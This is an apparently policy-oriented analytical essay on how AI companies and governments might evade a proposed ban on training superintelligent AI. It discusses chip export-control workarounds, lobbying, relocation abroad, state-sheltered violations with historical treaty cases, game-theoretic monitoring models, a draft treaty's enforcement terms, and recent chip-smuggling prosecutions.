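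The officials needed 12 months for their first revision and 18 for the second, while Nvidia needed about a month each time. If a regulator took a year to close a loophole in a training ban, a company would have time for four 90-day runs. The regulator might not notice the loophole at all, because an AI developer could keep its counting methods secret, whereas Nvidia had to tell customers what its chips could do.

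Smugglers also took restricted chips to China, but Nvidia designed its chips openly, and nobody has shown that doing so was illegal. Nvidia's case supports the view that large companies prefer avoidance, at least when it pays well. Nvidia earned billions from the permitted chips, so v was high. An AI company limited to small models might gain much less by staying within the law.

### Lawsuits and lobbying

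A developer could also train legally if a judge suspended the ban. It might argue that computer code is protected speech, that "superintelligence" is too vague a term to justify a prison sentence, or that the government owes compensation for idle data centres. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that federal judges should generally protect only the parties who sue, so every developer would want to join the case. If only one developer won, it could train while its rivals remained banned, which would give them a stronger reason to defy the ban.

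Congress can limit how long lawsuits delay a ban. Its 2024 law on TikTok required the Chinese owner to sell the app's US business or lose access to American app stores, and sent all challenges straight to one appeals court. TikTok sued in May 2024, lost there in December, and lost unanimously in the Supreme Court two days before the January deadline. The lawsuit did not delay the deadline, though President Trump then postponed enforcement.

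Lobbying can be more useful than redesign or litigation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pressed the Trump administration to relax the chip limits, and in July 2025 the company said it expected licences for the H20. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a share of the revenue, so Nvidia no longer needed a weaker chip to satisfy the old limits. The H200's performance score is almost seven times the H20's.

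AI companies would probably ask for exemptions on similar grounds, arguing that their work benefits the country. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called the Sanders-Casar proposal a profound mistake, arguing that better AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. Even a narrow exemption for medical research could let a company train a general model that can also write software or help design its successor.

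Companies might also lobby to keep regulators from updating the rules. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 in 2025 after business groups opposed it. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a developer. Hawley's S. 2938 would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only by a rule that Congress approved, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. Opponents of a lower threshold could therefore block it by persuading either the secretary or Congress.

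### Rules that are harder to work round

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains versions of the three main responses to avoidance. The head of a department that does not yet exist could adjust its 10^25 threshold, but only once a year. There might therefore be nobody able to lower it early in the pause, when companies would be looking for loopholes. The Commerce Department can act faster by notifying a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. It used such letters to restrict the A100 and H100 in August 2022, before it issued its general rule, and the H20 in 2025. A similar power over individual training projects would let officials stop an avoidance scheme without first changing the threshold for everyone.

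The bill's penalties also cover anyone who tries to "circumvent" it, as Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports. A company that split one large run into several smaller ones and combined the results would be an obvious target. The clause less clearly covers a company that trained one efficient model just below the limit. American judges tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, especially when the penalty is 20 years in prison.

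Tax law has a more precise version. Since 2010, a US statute has denied tax benefits to certain transactions unless they meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the arrangement, and a good-faith mistake is no defence. A training ban could similarly treat linked runs as one unless the developer showed a technical reason for separating them, with a heavier penalty if it had not disclosed the plan.

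Licensing before training is probably the best of the three, because disputes about counting would then delay the company's run. The bill's charters would require it after the pause, but a developer that planned to stay below the threshold would not need a charter. Congress could narrow that gap by requiring companies to register runs well below the limit, as the treaty draft does.

### Whether a frontier company could leave the United States

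A company that found no way round the ban might threaten to move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 analysis by the AI safety group Redwood Research, concludes that the US government could easily prevent such a move and probably would. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights.

The president can restrict chip exports without asking Congress, and moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Violating the export controls or orders made under the Act can lead to prison.

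Leaving without the chips would also be difficult. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. A departing company would struggle to buy replacement chips, because the government could threaten to cut chipmakers off from American equipment and software. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States, so the company might have trouble even paying salaries.

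A frontier company also could not move abroad secretly. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would need to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Even taking only the weights would attract attention, because a powerful model would appear abroad without any sign of the training needed to produce it.

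The emergency powers may be a little weaker than this suggests. They do not allow a president to block exports of "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A company could argue that model weights qualify. The government could probably get around this by placing the weights under export controls first, and it would keep its power over chips either way.

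A bigger assumption is that the president would want to stop the move. Redwood Research has good evidence that American officials want to keep the country's lead in AI, including the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and bipartisan support for chip controls. A president who supported the ban would have another reason to keep the company at home. But one who opposed it might prefer to protect the American lead by letting the company continue training in a friendly country, since Congress had stopped it from training in California.

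The current president might well take the second view. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Redwood Research describes powers that a president may use, but it doesn't argue that a reluctant president would have to use them.

Congress could write export restrictions into the ban. Sanders's data-centre bill, S. 4214, would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki. The sponsors' release for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the Orlando Advocate, mentions export controls only as a policy for the United States to pursue. That would leave the president much more discretion.

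### New sites and new companies abroad

A company that already has chips overseas may not need to move abroad. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 200 megawatts. At one kilowatt per chip, that would power 200,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about a day and a half. The chips would have gone there legally, and there would be no relocation for anyone to notice.

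Redwood Research expects that even a gradual move abroad would provoke the government, and that a company with foreign data centres would still depend on American suppliers and banks. This argument is strong against a company trying to escape American power altogether, but less convincing for one that stays American and only uses a gap in the statute. Courts presume that US laws apply only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a ban should expressly cover American companies and any firm they control, wherever they train. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, already forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world.

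Individual researchers could leave much more easily than their employers. Redwood Research doubts that what they remember would be enough to compete with American companies. Mistral's record partly supports that view. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in 2023, and it released respected models within months but has not overtaken the leading American developers. Under an American ban, though, those developers would stop advancing, and a slower foreign company could eventually pass them.

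The US government could try to restrict people as well as chips. Its October 2022 rules barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence. A similar rule for AI training would not bind the many researchers who are citizens of other countries, and it would be much harder to justify against an allied country where the work was legal.

New companies would still need computing power. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about six times the price of the 10,000 H100s needed for a month-long run of 10^25 operations. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations in the same time would need about $15 billion worth of chips, not counting buildings and electricity. Few start-ups could raise that much, and the American government could still pressure chipmakers not to supply them.

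## When a government might shelter its own companies

Every penalty described so far depends on the company's own government enforcing it. Under an international ban, that government might not want to punish the company. It might secretly provide chips because it wants the forbidden model for its armed forces, or it might choose not to investigate closely. Other countries would then have to find the violation and respond without being able to search the data centre or arrest the executives.

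Let h be the chance that the home government enforces the ban once somebody detects the violation. A sheltered company keeps its model and pays nothing, so the ban deters it only when

p × h ≥ G / (G + F)

In the earlier example, a company could gain $70 billion by defying the ban or lose its entire $1.4 trillion value, and a 5% chance of detection was enough to deter it if punishment was certain. If the company thinks its government has only a one-in-ten chance of enforcing the ban, the required chance of detection rises to about 48%. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is below about 5%, even certain detection won't deter it.

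A breach can occur on a country's territory without being state policy. China, for example, closed illegal CFC-11 plants after foreign measurements pointed to them. An American president who wanted superintelligence could also shelter a company, so the worry is not limited to China. Two Soviet programmes show that a government can break a treaty for a long time when it controls the people who would normally report the violation.

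### Biological weapons at a civilian organisation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that year and joined fully when it took effect in 1975. In between, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but its institutes also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people in the late 1980s, half of them at Biopreparat.

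Signs of the programme appeared early. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who doubted this could not prove otherwise. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the convention took effect.

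The convention had no inspectors and no organisation to check compliance. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Pasechnik's evidence led to no public penalty. The American and British governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to damage his reforms. Other governments might likewise keep quiet about an illegal training run if they needed the violator's help with something else.

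Grimes's formula for leaks gives a rough idea of how well a state can keep its staff quiet. If 60,000 people knew Biopreparat's secret and it had an even chance of coming out by the time Pasechnik defected, the leak rate was about 0.8 per million people per year, a fifth of the lowest rate Grimes found. Many of the 60,000 probably knew only about their own work, so the rate among those who understood the programme was higher. Still, Biopreparat's scientists could not report the crime to their own authorities, who had ordered it. Employees of a state-backed AI project would be in the same position, so a domestic reward for whistleblowers would be useless to them.

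### The whales that Soviet fleets did not report

Whaling countries created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty, and it limited catches and banned the hunting of some species. Soviet fleets began sending it false figures in 1948. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham estimated in 2014 that the fleets had killed about 534,000 whales by 1979 and failed to report about 179,000 of them. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but it killed more than 48,000 there.

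The whaling treaty required inspectors on the factory ships that processed the whales, but each ship's own government appointed them. These inspectors did nothing to stop a state that ran the fleet and wanted a bigger catch. Soviet crews earned bonuses for exceeding production targets, so a captain who obeyed the international limits risked losing the bonus and getting into trouble at home.

Whaling countries spent years discussing an exchange of foreign observers, which started only in 1972. Most of the illegal whaling then stopped. In 1993, 45 years after the false reporting began, Alexei Yablokov, an adviser to Yeltsin, revealed the full story with the help of Soviet biologists who had secretly kept the true records.

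Foreign observers worked well in whaling partly because a dead whale is hard to hide on a ship's deck. Foreign inspectors in a data centre would also need technical checks on chip use, which are still experimental. But national inspectors alone would not reassure a rival government, however good their instruments.

### How much monitoring would deter a rival country

An AI treaty would therefore have to deter governments as well as companies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much monitoring this would take. The players in his model are two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their most advanced AI. If one secretly resumes, the other has a limited time, called the response window, to find out and restart its own development. With a window of w months and monitoring that produces m findings a month on average, the chance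 of detecting the violation in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

In Gan's main example, each country values continued cooperation at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A secret advance that the other country fails to answer is worth 3.2. If the other country detects it in time, both go back to racing, and the violator gets 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better than cooperating once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Over a 12-month window, this requires a detection rate of about 0.032 per month, at which a violation would go undetected for 31 months on average.

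These numbers look low because cheating brings only a modest extra gain, and a country that gets caught loses much more. That level of monitoring meets Gan's condition, so cheating is unattractive on average, but a government that tries it anyway still has a 68% chance of advancing undetected for long enough to succeed. To reduce that chance to 10%, the monitors would need about 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

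The countries in the example would not accept that. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, the number of findings a month, so neither will accept more than about 0.056 findings a month.

The pause also requires more monitoring the longer it lasts. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips for permitted uses and that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up with the paused leader faster, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

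| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing is worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the window falls below about 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile for 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, cooperation lasts only 10.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so there would be no agreement at the assumed monitoring cost.

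### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan chose most of these inputs for illustration, including the value of each outcome, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader cheats. He says some of the national values are not based on evidence. The six-month lag and the 12 months the follower would need to catch up come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that every finding is true, although the meters described earlier produce false alarms.

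The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the main example, a follower succeeds as soon as it passes the leader's frozen AI. But under Gan's assumptions about research speed, the leader would be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it did nothing until a 36-month pause ended. A follower that cared only about reaching that level first would gain much less from cheating.

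Gan assumes that a country will respond to a violation it detects in time, because responding is in its interest. A potential violator might doubt this, as the quiet response to Pasechnik's evidence suggests. If r is the chance that the other country responds, the chance of detection needs to be at least 32% divided by r. At the highest level of monitoring the countries would pay for, the chance of detection at the start of the pause is about 49%, so the agreement would fail immediately if the follower believed r was below about 65%.

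Gan gives a reason why the response could be in doubt. When he assumes that building advanced AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, the leader would at first rather wait than restart the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The model does not include companies, so it cannot predict whether a particular firm would obey a ban. It is most relevant to a company whose government knows about and supports its secret training run. A government that wanted to comply could still prosecute its own companies, and its rival might prefer that to restarting the race.

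### The draft treaty's enforcement terms

Scher and colleagues propose a worldwide treaty that would let countries use satellites and their own intelligence services to look for violations. It would forbid members to hide AI activity from these methods or to punish whistleblowers, and would require them to offer whistleblowers asylum. That would have made it easier for someone like Pasechnik to leave earlier, though he would still have had to escape.

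A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the other country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But approval would require consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

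The draft would also allow less intrusive checks at data centres that are sensitive for national security. Governments would probably insist on this, but it could let a nominally civilian company secretly train a model in a military data centre, where foreign inspectors would see very little.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would agree not to retaliate against an action that met the treaty's conditions, and the council would review it afterwards.

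A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. It could still face military action if it later tried to build superintelligence.

The main objection is that these threats may not be believable against the countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war. They also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they name secret state-backed projects as one way their agreement could fail.

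*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that countries would not cheat if they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, because their leaders would want to survive. It points out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to expect compliance from leaders who are convinced of the danger, but others may see a small chance of disaster and a large chance of dominating their rivals. The Soviet leadership developed smallpox as a weapon despite knowing that it could spread back to its own people. However, it could store smallpox without releasing it, while a government that built a dangerous superintelligence might not be able to contain it.

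In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each move some chips into secret projects before monitoring began. A year's warning of inspections would give them time to build hidden data centres. Negotiators could reduce this risk by counting chips before agreeing on what to ban.

One option in the draft that avoids air strikes is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's registered clusters, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would be much quicker than sanctions and less dangerous than bombing, but it would not affect hidden chips. Each country would also have to trust that the other would not use the switches in an unrelated crisis, and that hackers could not take control of them.

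### The five-year pause in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would let development continue longer before pausing it. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, both would declare their computing power, let inspectors count their chips, train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent.

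The pause would last 60 months, while cooperation lasts 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Cheaper monitoring or a faster response could extend the agreement, so Gan does not conclude that Plan A must fail. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and verified it, cooperation in his example would last 25.5 months.

Limiting new chips would probably help more, because the response window shrinks only as computing power grows. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let its council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. Countries could still replace old chips but could not use the pause to build up computing power for a sudden return to training. Chipmakers would lose sales and AI companies would have less capacity to serve customers, so both would probably lobby against the cap.

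### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Countries could also threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tried to build an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly and then with open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks. If every government expected this, none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, not calling for attacks.

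A government could shield a company from fines and prison sentences by refusing to prosecute, but it might not be able to protect the company's data centres from a foreign attack. Investors would also hesitate to pay for a $10 billion cluster that another country had threatened to disable.

The threat of sabotage works only if each country can see what the other is doing and is able to sabotage it, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. A country might hide a training run. A government might also mistakenly attack a data centre that was only serving customers, or blame a rival for an ordinary power failure.

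*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the more serious objection that AI companies and governments will try to protect their projects from hackers and spies, and that better surveillance may make covert sabotage impossible. Rivals could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Ordinary security improvements could therefore weaken deterrence. Under a treaty with inspections, a suspicious government could at least seek an inspection before attacking.

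Research on finding hidden data centres does not settle how to respond once one is found. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, analyse detection but leave open what response would deter a violation. Without such a response, the ban could fail even if the monitoring worked.

### What chip smuggling shows about border controls

American export controls are the closest current test of whether a country can keep AI chips from a rival. Smugglers have found several ways around the limits on sales to China.

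In the largest known case, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, in March 2026. One was Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they allegedly had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth to China. The servers mostly contained Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

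At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $510 million would buy about 16,000 chips. Together in one data centre, those chips could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 18 days, or reach the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 in less than two days. The smuggled chips may well have gone to many different buyers, and Nvidia says it does not service or support diverted systems, which would make a large cluster harder to keep running. But this one alleged scheme moved enough hardware to break either limit.

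The alleged deception of inspectors is even more relevant to a training ban. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance staff recorded a count of 2,107 servers. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, prosecutors say inspectors saw non-working dummies while the real machines were already in China. The indictment also describes a December 2025 recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Treaty inspectors should therefore make each server perform a calculation instead of counting boxes and reading labels.

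One defendant, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its rules.

Other alleged schemes were simpler. In Florida, prosecutors allege that smugglers bought chips through Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the group allegedly exported hundreds of Nvidia chips using false shipping papers. In Houston, prosecutors say that warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people in another case, in which 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China.

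Some routes may not require false labels. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That closes some routes through third countries, about four years after the controls began.

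The prosecutions show that the American authorities catch some smugglers, but not what share they catch. Prosecutors also took more than a year after the first orders to file the Super Micro charges, though investigators had presumably learned of the scheme some months before the filing. A treaty's enforcers could easily miss Gan's 12-month window if they detected diverted chips at the same speed.

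American policy has been inconsistent as well. According to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), the Justice Department revealed a smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump agreed to the H200 sales. A company deciding whether to break a ban would notice if its government was punishing a trade while permitting part of it.

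Export controls are harder to enforce than a treaty in one respect, because China never agreed to them and has no duty to help enforce them. If China joined a ban, it would have to register its chips and admit foreign inspectors, who could look for smuggled servers in China, as American officials can rarely do now. But if the Chinese government wanted to protect the company that had the servers, it could still try to keep inspectors out of the building where they were kept.
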